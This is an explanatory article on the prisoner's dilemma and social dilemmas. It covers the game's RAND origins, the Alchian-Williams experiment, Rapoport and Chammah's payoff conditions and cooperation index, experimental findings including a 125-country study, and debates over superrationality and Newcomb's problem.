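# The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Dilemmas as Models of Collective-Action Failure

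## The prisoner's dilemma and where it came from

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated than if neither did. It is the smallest case of a social dilemma, a situation in which people who each choose what is best for themselves all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The term "game" comes from game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military, devised the game in 1950. Economists, political scientists, biologists and philosophers have since used it to think about why groups fail to do things that would benefit every member. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's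 Dilemma* (1997) reports 62,000 Google Scholar results for the name.

### The story and the table

Police are holding two suspects in separate cells. The prosecutor is sure they committed a serious crime together but cannot prove it, and makes each the same offer. If both stay silent, each will serve one year on a minor charge. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the first will serve three months and the second ten years. If both confess, each will serve eight years. Each must choose without knowing the other's choice, and each cares only about their own sentence. These figures come from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), and *Prisoners of Reason* (Amadae, 2015) also uses them.

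| | Second prisoner stays silent | Second prisoner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First prisoner stays silent** | First: 1 year. Second: 1 year | First: 10 years. Second: 3 months |
| **First prisoner confesses** | First: 3 months. Second: 10 years | First: 8 years. Second: 8 years |

Game theorists call the two suspects *players*. A *strategy* is a player's plan of action, which in a game with a single move is just one of the two choices. By convention silence counts as *cooperating* and confession as *defecting*. The cooperation is with the other prisoner, not with the police. A *payoff* is what an outcome is worth to a player, and since the numbers in this table are time in prison, a smaller number means a better payoff. (The four possible payoffs also have standard letters: T for defecting alone, R for joint cooperation, P for joint defection and S for cooperating alone.)

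If the second prisoner stays silent (the left-hand column), the first serves a year for staying silent or three months for confessing, so confessing saves nine months. If the second confesses (the right-hand column), the first serves ten years for staying silent or eight for confessing, so confessing saves two years. Confessing is therefore a *dominant strategy*, a choice that leaves a player better off whatever the others do, and the first prisoner has no need to guess what the second will do. The second prisoner faces the same payoffs and reaches the same conclusion, so both confess and each serves eight years, when each could have served one if both had stayed silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, for this argument to work, each player needs to know only their own payoffs, not the other's payoffs or whether the other is rational.

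Joint confession also follows from a more general idea, the *Nash equilibrium*, which John Nash published in 1950 as a graduate student at Princeton. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, explain that if all the players announced their strategies at the same moment, nobody would want to reconsider. Joint silence fails this test because either prisoner could reduce a one-year sentence to three months by confessing. The outcomes in which only one prisoner confesses fail because the silent one could reduce ten years to eight by confessing too. Joint confession is the only equilibrium in the table, since a prisoner who alone switched to silence would go from eight years to ten. Dominance is a more demanding property, and many games have equilibria but no dominant strategy, so their players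 have to guess what the others will do.

The result is a dilemma because the equilibrium is bad for both players. Economists call an outcome *Pareto optimal*, after Vilfredo Pareto, when no other outcome would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Joint silence is Pareto optimal. So are the two outcomes in which one player serves three months and the other ten years, because any change would lengthen the shorter sentence. Pareto optimality is a weak standard and has nothing to do with fairness. Of the four outcomes, only joint confession fails to meet it, and that is the outcome the players reach when each follows their dominant strategy.

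The argument so far depends only on the order of the prison sentences, so each step still holds if eight years becomes nine or three months becomes an acquittal. Payoffs that give only an order are called *ranked*, or ordinal. *Measured*, or cardinal, payoffs also show how much better one outcome is than another, and players need them when they have to weigh chances or add up several rounds. For example, a prisoner who thinks the other is equally likely to confess or stay silent can expect a little over four years by confessing and five and a half by staying silent, which can't be calculated from a ranking. Even then, years measure the payoff accurately only for someone who minds the tenth year exactly as much as the first.

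The dilemma depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes, so it doesn't require a prison. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one, and each likes the other's colour better. Each must decide whether to give their cap to the other. Each would most like to have both caps, then to swap, then to keep their own cap, and least of all to have none. Keeping the cap is dominant, so they don't swap, though both would prefer swapping to keeping their own caps. Ordinary trade has the same structure when nothing enforces the bargain.

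### The experiment at RAND

The prisoner's dilemma began as a test of Nash's idea of equilibrium on real people. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had founded game theory with a 1944 book, but for players who cannot make binding agreements, their account of equilibrium covered little beyond two-person games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, a limit that Nash's definition did not have. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians RAND had recruited to think about military strategy, wanted to know whether people would settle on a Nash equilibrium when a different outcome would pay both players more.

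In January 1950 they asked two colleagues to play. One was Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the other was John Williams, a mathematician at RAND. The two played the same game a hundred times in a row and communicated nothing except their choices. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the payoffs, which were in cents. Here they are with the choices relabelled as cooperating and defecting:

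| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | Alchian ½, Williams 1 | Alchian −1, Williams 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | Alchian 1, Williams −1 | Alchian 0, Williams ½ |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma because defecting is dominant for both men, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. But the payoffs are asymmetric. When both cooperate, Williams earns twice what Alchian does, and when both defect, Williams earns half a cent and Alchian earns nothing.

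If both had defected in every round, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents; if both had always cooperated, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar. Roth reports that they actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents. Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times, according to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, a web page that draws on William Poundstone's popular history of the game. The counts and earnings together imply that, of the hundred rounds, both cooperated in 60, both defected in 14, Alchian alone defected in 18, and Williams alone defected in 8.

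Both men logged comments during the match, and these explain much of the pattern. Williams saw early on that steady cooperation would pay. Alchian began by expecting defection and came round to cooperation after about ten rounds, but he still defected occasionally because he thought a fair result would leave their totals roughly equal. *fairness vs goodness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, interprets the match as a conflict between these two ideas of what the players should aim for. Williams saw the defections as treachery and responded by defecting in the next round. "He can't stand success," he wrote of Alchian. Alchian did fairly well by his own standard, since the gap between their totals was 25 cents, where either constant defection or constant cooperation would have left it at 50. Compared with constant defection, he gained four-fifths of what constant cooperation would have added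 to his earnings, while Williams gained less than a third.

Flood and Dresher concluded that people do not in general play Nash equilibria. They thought a principle of "splitting the difference" better described behaviour in such games, and *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) proposed adding it to the usual theory. They had shown a draft to Nash, who disagreed, and they printed his reply in their report.

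Nash objected that "the experiment really amounts to having the players play one large multimove game". Alchian and Williams could each respond in one round to what the other had done in the previous one, so the hundred rounds were not separate games. A strategy in the long game is a complete plan, including how to react to everything the other player might do. Nash conceded that constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium, but he described another pair of strategies in which each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects for ever. He wrote that this pair comes very close to being an equilibrium over a hundred rounds, and is exactly one if nobody knows when the game will stop or if later payoffs count for less than earlier ones. Two players who know which round is the last can in principle reason backwards from it to defection in the first, but Nash thought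 a hundred rounds were too many for anyone to do this. He expected nearly steady cooperation with a flurry of aggression at the end. According to the Stanford University page, both men cooperated in every round from 83 to 98, then Alchian defected in round 99 and both defected in round 100.

Nash was also struck by how inefficient the two players had been: "One would have thought them more rational." He proposed a better test, in which players would rotate among different opponents and nobody would learn what the others had chosen until all the trials were over.

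Flood and Dresher thanked Nash and kept their interpretation. They had a point, since constant defection is the exact equilibrium on Nash's reading as well as theirs, and Alchian and Williams came nowhere near it. But Nash was right about the experiment's limits. It doesn't show how people behave in a single round with a stranger, which is the situation the prisoners are in. It also tested only one pair of players, academics who knew each other. Its broad finding has still held up well for such a small study. Roth notes that later experimenters have many times found the same mixture of cooperation and defection, well short of full cooperation and well away from equilibrium.

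### How the game got its story and its name

Albert Tucker, the Princeton mathematician who supervised Nash's thesis, added the prisoners. He was preparing a talk on game theory for the psychologists at Stanford when, according to Holt and Roth, he saw Flood and Dresher's numbers on a blackboard at RAND. He wanted something that an audience without mathematics could follow, so he made up a story about the prisoners.

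*Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) reprints the one-page handout Tucker wrote for his talk in May 1950. Two men face a joint charge, and the police hold them separately. If only one confesses, he gets a reward of one unit and the other pays a fine of two. If both confess, each pays a fine of one. If neither confesses, both go free. Tucker made the game symmetric, which removed the unequal payoffs that Alchian and Williams had quarrelled about. In his version, neither player needs to defect to even the score, because joint cooperation gives both the same payoff.

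Tucker called the handout "A Two-Person Dilemma". Many accounts also credit him with the name "prisoner's dilemma", but the Stanford Encyclopedia, following Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, traces its first appearance in print to Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook. The confusion may come from a 1983 reprint of the handout, which added the name as a subtitle. Luce and Raiffa called the story popular and "known as the prisoner's dilemma", so people were probably already using the name in conversation.

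Who discovered the game is a harder question. Rasmusen (2000), in the chapter introductions for *Readings in Games and Information*, asks whether the credit belongs to the men who devised the payoffs or to the man who devised the story, and does not decide. Nash and Raiffa are also candidates. Nash's dissertation contains a game with the same structure, the second of six examples, though he drew no special attention to it. Raiffa was running his own informal experiments at about the same time, and later remarked that economists had probably known long before 1950 that dominant strategies could leave everyone worse off.

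Philosophers had come close to the idea. In the 1740 volume of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume imagined two neighbouring farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain if each helped with the other's harvest. But the second farmer expects that the first, once his own corn is in, will have no reason to return the favour, so he does not help. Each works alone, and both lose part of their crop. The farmers act in turn, while the prisoners act at the same time, but in both games an exchange that both players want does not happen because neither can rely on the other. Hume used the case to explain why people need promises.

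Amadae traces how theorists applied the game first to nuclear strategy, by the end of the 1960s to arms control, and later to public goods, pollution and climate change. The game can be applied so widely because nothing in its table depends on the story about prisoners. A government may judge that it is safer with more weapons whether or not its rival builds them, though both would rather have saved the money. A fishing crew that takes more fish keeps all of the extra catch but bears only a small part of the damage to the stock. *The Commons Dilemma Game*, an early paper on versions with many players, uses the example of pollution. Someone who does not buy a device to reduce it keeps all the money saved, while everybody shares the harm. That is true whether or not other people buy one, yet everyone would prefer that everyone did. With only two players, the paper's game becomes the prisoner's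 dilemma. Whether a real case is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the people involved actually rank the outcomes. A government that would gladly disarm if it could be sure its rival would do the same is not in one, because it ranks the outcomes differently.

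## Rapoport's four payoffs and the conditions on them

The standard notation for the game comes from *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1965), a book by Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah that did much to make the game a laboratory tool. Rapoport was a mathematician who worked at the University of Michigan from 1955 to 1970. Simpson (2018), in *Game Theory and Peace Research*, counts him among the leading peace researchers of his time. He thought the game showed how people or governments could be trapped without anyone being wicked or stupid.

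### The ranking

A symmetric two-player game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. T > R means that defecting against a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating, and P > S means that the same is true against a defector, so defecting is dominant. R > P means that both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Greed* is T − R, the amount a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, and *fear* is P − S, the amount a player saves by not being exploited.

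The usual numbers are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In each cell below, the first player's payoff comes first.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The dilemma remains under a somewhat weaker ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows a tie either between T and R or between P and S, but not both. Defecting then never gives a lower payoff than cooperating and sometimes gives a higher one, so there is still a reason to defect. The two players can also have different payoffs, as Alchian and Williams did, because the argument never compares one player's payoffs with the other's.

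Both players may defect even if T > R fails for one of them. A government that would prefer to disarm if its rival did will still arm if it knows that the rival prefers to arm whether or not the first government disarms. Both are then worse off than if they had disarmed. Unlike the prisoners, this government needs to know its rival's preferences to reach its decision.

### Why taking turns must not pay

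Rapoport and Chammah added another condition, 2R > T + S. Under this condition, a player gets more from two rounds of joint cooperation than from exploiting the other player in one round and being exploited in the next. With the standard numbers, the totals are 6 and 5.

Without the condition, mutual cooperation may not be the best outcome for the pair. If T rises from 5 to 8 and the other payoffs stay the same, the ranking still holds, since 8 > 3 > 1 > 0, and defecting is still dominant. But if the players take turns defecting, each gets 8 in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 4 a round, while steady cooperation gives each only 3. An experimenter who counted each lone defection as a failure to cooperate would then misread two people who had found the better arrangement.

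The problem can arise even in a single round, without any agreement about whose turn it is. Suppose that, with T at 8, each player privately cooperates with a probability of three-quarters. Both cooperate with probability 9/16, each is the lone defector with probability 3/16, and both defect with probability 1/16. A player's expected payoff is (9 × 3 + 3 × 8 + 3 × 0 + 1 × 1)/16, or 3.25, slightly more than certain cooperation gives. In general, if both players cooperate with the same probability *p*, each expects

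*p*²R + *p*(1 − *p*)(T + S) + (1 − *p*)²P.

The slope of this expression at *p* = 1 is 2R − (T + S). When it is negative, both players would gain if both cooperated slightly less often. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls a game a *pure* prisoner's dilemma when no such mixture can improve on joint cooperation for both players. The condition concerns what the two players should want jointly. It does not make turn-taking or mixing an equilibrium of the single game, where each player still does best to defect.

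A ranking of the payoffs can't show whether 2R is larger than T + S, so checking this condition requires measured payoffs. Bill and Rose's cap exchange meets it. If each player values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, then T is 3, R is 2, P is 1 and S is 0, so 2R is 4 and T + S is 3. In Flood and Dresher's game, taking turns at defecting would have earned Alchian nothing and Williams half a cent a round on average, the same as if both had always defected.

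Almost nobody includes the mirror condition, P ≤ ½(T + S), in the definition. It means that a lone cooperator does not lower the pair's total below what mutual defection gives. If it fails, someone who cooperates with a defector loses more than the defector gains.

Many experiments have ignored the turn-taking condition, which can affect their apparent findings. In *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2021) reexamined Friederike Mengel's 2018 pooled analysis of 73 games in which people met a partner once or changed partners between rounds. Mengel had found that people cooperated less when a cooperator stood to lose a larger share of P by meeting a defector. Only 36 of the games satisfied both of Rapoport and Chammah's conditions, and in those games the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

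### An index of how inviting cooperation is

Games that meet both conditions can still differ greatly in how hard it is to cooperate. Rapoport and Chammah wanted one number that would predict how often people would do so. According to O'Grady (1970), in *Attribution of Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, they began from the conjecture that cooperation becomes more frequent as R and S rise and less frequent as T and P rise. If payoffs measure what outcomes are worth to a player, the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so only ratios of differences between payoffs should matter. Four payoffs leave room for two independent ratios. Rapoport and Chammah settled on a single one that best fitted the cooperation they observed:

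(R − P) / (T − S).

For the standard numbers, this *cooperation index* is (3 − 1)/(5 − 0), or 0.4. It always lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value should go with more cooperation. The distance from T to S is the sum of greed, the gain from joint cooperation (R − P), and fear, which are 2, 2 and 1 for the standard numbers. The index is therefore the gain from joint cooperation as a share of that distance.

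The index also has a meaning in repeated play. Suppose a partner copies a player's previous move with probability *q* and otherwise does the opposite. A player who always cooperates then averages *q*R + (1 − *q*)S a round, and one who always defects averages *q*P + (1 − *q*)T. Steady cooperation has the higher average when *q* is above 1/(1 + index), which is 5/7 for the standard numbers. The higher the index, the less consistently the partner has to match the player's moves for steady cooperation to do better. Grofman and Pool (1977), in *How to Make Cooperation the Optimizing Strategy in a Two-Person Game*, proved a related result, that the lowest frequency of matching that makes pure cooperation a player's best response changes in only one direction as the index rises.

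The index predicts cooperation fairly well, even in games played only once. Gächter and colleagues had 62 students at the University of Nottingham play 15 different games for money, without learning any outcome until the end. Cooperation ranged from 37 to 77 per cent across the games, and its rank correlation with the index was 0.82, where 1 would mean that the index ranked the games in exactly the same order as their cooperation rates.

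But two of the games had the same index, 0.49, and very different rates of cooperation. In one, joint cooperation paid each player £8.40 and joint defection £4.80, and 53 per cent of choices were cooperative. In the other, joint cooperation paid £5 and joint defection 20 pence, and 76 per cent of choices were cooperative. Joint cooperation therefore paid 25 times as much as joint defection in the second game, but less than twice as much in the first. The index ignores this ratio by design, since adding the same sum to all four payoffs does not change the index. The gain from joint cooperation over joint defection, as a proportion of R, was a better predictor of how the games ranked on cooperation, with a correlation of 0.92.

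Another weakness is that the formula gives greed and fear equal weight. In a further experiment, with Nottingham students and workers on an online platform, Gächter and colleagues varied the two incentives separately. People cooperated less when exploiting a cooperator would bring a larger proportional gain, but a larger proportional loss from being exploited made no detectable difference. The published version of the research, *The role of payoff parameters for cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024), covers 1,993 participants in three experiments. Its most robust finding is that cooperation rises with the gain of joint cooperation over joint defection, which supports the numerator of Rapoport and Chammah's fraction but leaves the denominator more doubtful.

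### Three hundred rounds

In Rapoport and Chammah's main series of experiments, seventy pairs of male students played 300 rounds each. Ten pairs played each of seven versions of the game, which differed in their payoffs. Other series used pairs of women and mixed-sex pairs.

The players' average rate of cooperation fell at first and later recovered. Rapoport thought it fell because players were disappointed when their early attempts to cooperate met with defection, and recovered as they gradually developed an unspoken agreement. Researchers who ran only a short experiment would see just the decline and might conclude that experience teaches people to defect.

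The early fall in cooperation may not be general. In *Persistent Cooperation and Gender Differences in Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, Colman, Pulford and Krockow (2018) ran 300 rounds without a break on computers in Britain and found no decline except in the last few rounds. They did reproduce the 1960s finding that men paired with men cooperated almost twice as often as women paired with women. This difference has no settled explanation. O'Grady notes that it was absent from the first two rounds in Rapoport and Chammah's data, which suggests that it arose from how partners reacted to each other rather than from how willing men and women were to cooperate at the start. Other experiments of the period found no lasting difference.

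The most important result is that, after a period of mixed play, most individual pairs *locked in*, meaning they settled into long runs of joint cooperation or joint defection and seldom left them. Rounds in which only one player cooperated became rare.

*War Hawks and Peace Doves*, a study by Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues including Rapoport, used a graded version of the game in which each player had twenty tokens and chose how many to turn over. Each token turned over took one unit from its owner and gave the partner two, so each player earned 20 if both turned over all their tokens and nothing if neither turned over any. For half of the 64 pairs, the tokens showed missiles on one side and factories on the other, so that turning one over stood for disarming. After 55 plays, 26 pairs were cooperating almost fully, 17 were hardly cooperating at all and 21 were in between.

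The researchers had also given the players five personality tests, and the average scores of the three groups did not differ significantly. The only hint of an effect was that pairs in which both members tolerated ambiguity well were more likely to end up cooperating. Players' attitudes to international cooperation did not predict how they played, even in the missile version. One player, an active campaigner for disarmament, kept betraying his partner, and explained that he had felt he ought to disarm but could not resist the chance of a big gain. Since strangers paired at random so often come to behave alike, their interaction probably matters more than the personalities and attitudes they start with.

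Some people exploit a partner who never retaliates. In experiments that Rapoport later summarised, a programmed partner cooperated in every round whatever the subject did. About half of the subjects cooperated fully in return, and about half defected throughout and took the highest payoff each time. O'Grady expected people to take advantage of an unconditional cooperator because they would regard that partner as a martyr. He tested this with 120 subjects, who each played 150 rounds against a simulated partner. They cooperated less with an unconditional cooperator than with a partner whose cooperation depended on their own, and the difference grew as the partner's pattern became clearer. In a smaller follow-up, only the men behaved this way, while the women cooperated more with the unconditional partner.

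An average hides most of this. If half the subjects always cooperate and half never do, the cooperation rate is 50 per cent, which describes none of them. Similarly, the 43 pairs in the token game that had settled one way or the other were together turning between a half and two-thirds of their tokens, though no single pair was near that level. A smooth curve can also mislead, because if pairs switch abruptly to cooperation at different times, their average still rises gradually. And since two players who react to each other are not independent observations, the average for one of Rapoport and Chammah's seven versions rests on ten histories, not on 6,000 individual choices. If one or two of those pairs had settled the other way, the average would have changed considerably.

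### Two kinds of rationality

Rapoport cared about these experiments because he thought the theory could not settle what people should do. He accepted the usual idea of rational choice for zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. But he and Chammah wrote, in a passage Simpson quotes, that when interests partly coincide the paradox "forces a re-examination of our concept of rational decision". If reasoning can support either choice, it is worth finding out which one people make.

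Rapoport returned to the point in "Prisoner's Dilemma: Recollections and Observations" (1974), an essay in a collection he edited on game theory and conflict. A choice is *individually rational* when it is best for the person making it, given whatever the others do. It is *collectively rational* when it is part of the plan that would be best for everyone if everyone followed it. In most everyday decisions nobody notices the difference, but in the prisoner's dilemma the two standards lead to opposite choices.

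Mutual cooperation is clearly best by the collective standard only when the turn-taking condition, 2R > T + S, holds. If T were 8, taking turns defecting would be better by that standard, so a defection could be part of the players' plan.

The conflict does not require selfish players, although Rapoport usually described it as one between self-interest and the common interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the payoffs can stand for any goals, so people who each rationally pursue an unselfish aim may all achieve less of it than if they had not acted rationally. Rapoport went on to argue that a rational player should cooperate. Most game theorists reject that conclusion, but his description of the conflict does not depend on it.

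After the quarrel ended, Rapoport's description of a social dilemma as a situation that sets individual against collective rationality remained in use. It became the usual definition among researchers who study learning agents (computer programs that improve their choices by trial and error). A 2017 paper by Joel Leibo and colleagues, which became a model for much of this work, opened with the idea and cited Rapoport's 1974 essay for it. The wording is looser than T > R > P > S because it does not require defecting to be dominant. Leibo and colleagues kept the turn-taking condition but required only greed or fear, not both, so their definition also covers games in which a player's best choice depends on what the other does.

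## The argument for defecting, premise by premise

The usual case for defecting, which Rapoport rejected, has four premises:

1. The payoffs include everything the players care about.
2. Neither player's choice affects the other's.
3. The players meet once, and nobody can enforce a promise between them.
4. A player who has a dominant strategy should choose it.

Since defecting is dominant in a prisoner's dilemma, the four premises together imply that a rational player defects. A defender of cooperation must reject at least one of them. But some objections show only that the people are playing a different game, in which an orthodox game theorist might cooperate too.

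### Payoffs and what people care about

The numbers in the table usually represent money, years in prison or some other visible outcome. In *Social Dilemmas*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1980) distinguished these *payoffs* from *utilities*, which reflect everything that moves a person to choose, including altruism, social norms and conscience. He wrote that few people would take $500 for themselves and nothing for a friend if they could have $498 each. So people may cooperate in what looks like a dilemma because it is not one when measured in utilities.

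Players who care enough about each other no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the standard payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) are dollars, and each player values a dollar for the other at a fraction *w* of a dollar for themselves. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*. If *w* is below a quarter, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If *w* is above two-thirds, cooperating is dominant. Between those values, each player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does.

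Game theorists usually reply that the table should have contained the utilities. Ken Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, calls the analysis of the game trivial and unworthy of its enormous literature. On his view, payoffs simply record what a player would choose. If Adam would defect knowing that Eve was going to cooperate, the theorist makes T larger than R. If he would also defect knowing that Eve was going to defect, the theorist makes P larger than S. Since Adam would defect in either case, he will also defect, if he is consistent, when he doesn't know what Eve will do. Adam then defects more or less by definition, and if he cooperates, the theorist has written down the wrong table.

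Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, accepts the conclusion but denies that it is true by definition. Players choose strategies rather than outcomes, and their choices show only which of the four outcomes they reached, not how they rank the others. Binmore gets the full ranking by asking what Adam would do if he already knew Eve's choice, but Adam doesn't know it in the actual game. If such questions are allowed, Lehtinen argues, one could equally ask Adam to choose between joint cooperation and joint defection, and he would choose joint cooperation. Lehtinen concludes that payoffs should represent preferences that players have before they choose. Defecting is still rational on this view, because dominance is a good reason to choose it.

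Lehtinen seems to be right about this. Binmore's last step goes from what Adam would do if he knew Eve's choice to what he does when he doesn't know it. That step also depends on Eve's choice being independent of his, and no definition of payoffs can guarantee that. But both agree that someone who cooperates in a supposed prisoner's dilemma had motives the payoff table left out, which is the most important point for interpreting experiments.

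This protects the argument, but it also means that the argument can't be used to predict what players will do until somebody finds out what they want. Northcott and Alexandrova complain that game theorists define utility so thinly that almost anything could count as maximising it. The students who cooperated in Gächter and colleagues' study turned down the choice that paid more money, but they may have preferred to cooperate. *Unrewarded Cooperation* (Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov, 2025) provides some direct evidence of such preferences. It reports high rates of cooperation in a game where neither choice paid the chooser more. A model in which people also care about others' payoffs could explain this, while misplaced optimism about the other players could not. However, the researchers had to extend the model to explain why cooperation fell when the payoffs changed.

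### A test in 125 countries

The largest experiment on cooperation shows why the distinction matters. *Homo cooperans* (2026), a paper in *Science* by the economists Armin Falk, Teodora Boneva, Peter Andre and Felix Chopra, covers 101,123 people in 125 countries. Gallup World Poll interviewers reached them by telephone or in person. Each participant had an anonymous partner from the same country and chose between $100 and $70, or the local equivalent. If both chose $70, the researchers would give $400 to a charity that fights global warming. If only one did, that person gave up $30 and the charity got nothing.

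*Most people cooperate* (University of Bonn, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of people worldwide chose to cooperate, but that people expected, on average, only 47 per cent of others to do so. The average expectation was too low in 124 of the 125 countries. In Germany, 86 per cent cooperated, while people expected about 48 per cent to. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by the same team, gives national cooperation rates from 28 per cent in Egypt to over 90 per cent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan.

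The university describes the choice as a social dilemma. Whether it is one for the players depends on what the donation is worth to them. Let *v* be the sum of money that a player would value as much as the $400 donation. That player's payoffs are then:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 70 + *v* | 70 |
| **Player defects** | 100 | 100 |

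If *v* is below 30, defecting is dominant, but the player loses nothing by mutual defection, because they value $100 more than $70 and the donation. If *v* is above 30, the player prefers joint cooperation to every other outcome, and the game is an *assurance game*, in which cooperating is best if the other cooperates and defecting is best if the other defects. No value of *v* makes the game a prisoner's dilemma in the player's own preferences, because that would need T > R > P, and 70 + *v* would have to be both below and above 100.

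The game is a dilemma only if the donation's value to other people also counts. Joint cooperation costs the pair $60 and sends $400 to the charity, which at its prices would offset about 14 tons of carbon dioxide, nearly as much as an average American causes in a year. If both players care little about this, each does best when both defect. The conflict is then between the pair and the people outside the game, who lose out, whereas two prisoners who both confess harm each other.

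The experiment therefore mainly shows how many people will risk $30 for a joint result they value more, not that most people choose a dominated strategy. Someone who cares only about the money and the donation should cooperate if the chance that the other player cooperates is above 30/*v*. If the donation is worth $50 to a player, the required chance is 60 per cent. This player should cooperate at the true rate of 69 per cent but defect at the expected rate of 47 per cent. In a prisoner's dilemma, correcting a player's belief about the cooperation rate would not change which choice was better.

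The University of Bonn reports that people who expected others to cooperate were much more likely to cooperate themselves. Part of this correlation may arise because people often judge what others will do from their own inclinations. The researchers also told a random half of the participants that most of the world's population regards climate change as a serious problem, and both expected and actual cooperation rose. The random assignment makes this better evidence that expectations affect cooperation, but the message could also have raised cooperation by persuading people that the donation was worth more.

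The stakes were also small. Payment was possible in 114 of the countries, but the researchers would draw only one of those and pay a tenth of its participants. Each choice therefore had about a 1 in 1,140 chance of counting, which makes the expected cost of cooperating less than three cents. The expected donation shrinks in proportion, so the low odds should not affect someone who weighs only the cost and the donation. But some participants may also have wanted to give the interviewer a creditable answer, and the odds don't weaken that wish, so some cooperators may have valued the donation at less than $30. Still, Andre and colleagues found that countries with more cooperation in the experiment also had higher rates of blood donation and Covid vaccination. Cooperation rates also correlated weakly with those in an earlier 42-country study that used an actual prisoner's dilemma, but not with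 an index drawn from the many older experiments.

### When the other player thinks alike

Rapoport's case for cooperating rests on the symmetry of the game. Both players are rational and face the same payoffs, so the rational choice for one must also be the rational choice for the other. They will therefore both cooperate or both defect. Since both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection, each should cooperate. The philosopher Lawrence Davis defended a similar argument in the 1970s, and in 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called such reasoning *superrationality*.

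The last step is the weak one. If reason recommends defecting, both players defect, and that outcome is just as symmetrical. Symmetry implies that the players will choose alike, but not which choice they will make. To conclude that cooperating is rational, a player has to assume that if they cooperated, the other would too, and nothing in the game makes that true. According to van Basshuysen's *Book review* (2017), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objects that the argument changes the game by leaving only the two outcomes in which the players choose alike. Binmore compares the argument to his mother's question, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?", and gives the answer he silently gave as a child, that he is not everybody. He thinks Kant and Spinoza made the same mistake as his mother.

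The argument for cooperating is harder to dismiss if the players are actually alike, and not just both rational. If the other player is an exact replica, built so that both always do the same thing, a player who cooperates is sure to get R and one who defects is sure to get P. Even if the likeness is imperfect, with the standard payoffs cooperating has the higher expected payoff as long as the two choices match with a probability above 5/7, whichever choice the player makes. The same threshold applies to a partner who usually copies a player's previous move.

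But a copying partner cooperates because the player did, whereas one replica's choice has no effect on the other's. The causal reply is that the other player has some chance *p* of cooperating, which the first player cannot change. Cooperating then gives 3*p* on average and defecting gives 1 + 4*p*, so defecting is better by 1 + *p* whatever *p* is. On this view, cooperating would be evidence that the replica cooperates too, but would not cause it to do so.

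The same disagreement arises over *Newcomb's problem*, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized. A clear box holds a thousand dollars, and a closed box holds either a million or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the closed one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. People who take only the closed box tend to leave with a million dollars, while people who take both tend to leave with a thousand. Yet the contents are already fixed, and whatever the closed box holds, taking both boxes brings a thousand dollars more than taking only the closed one.

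David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between similar players is a Newcomb problem. Suppose that cooperating means giving up $1,000, and that each player receives $1,000,000 if the other cooperates. T is then $1,001,000, R is $1,000,000, P is $1,000 and S is $0. The other player's choice determines whether the player gets the million, as the prediction does in Newcomb's problem. Because the players are similar, the player's own choice is evidence of what the other will choose. Under *evidential decision theory*, the player should choose the act that would be the best news, and so should cooperate. Lewis defended *causal decision theory*, under which the player should choose the act with the best effects, and so should defect.

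Lewis thought the link showed that cases in which the two theories disagree are not rare. His claim is plausible when a million is at stake against a thousand, because evidential reasoning then favours cooperating once the probability that the choices match exceeds 50.05 per cent, and even a slight resemblance between the players is enough. With the standard payoffs, the probability must exceed 71 per cent, and randomly paired strangers fall far short of that. If half of a population cooperates, a player's partner will make the same choice only half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that real twins do cooperate more than strangers, though nobody suggests that they reason this way. Philosophers remain divided over replicas, and Bermúdez denies that the two puzzles are the same.

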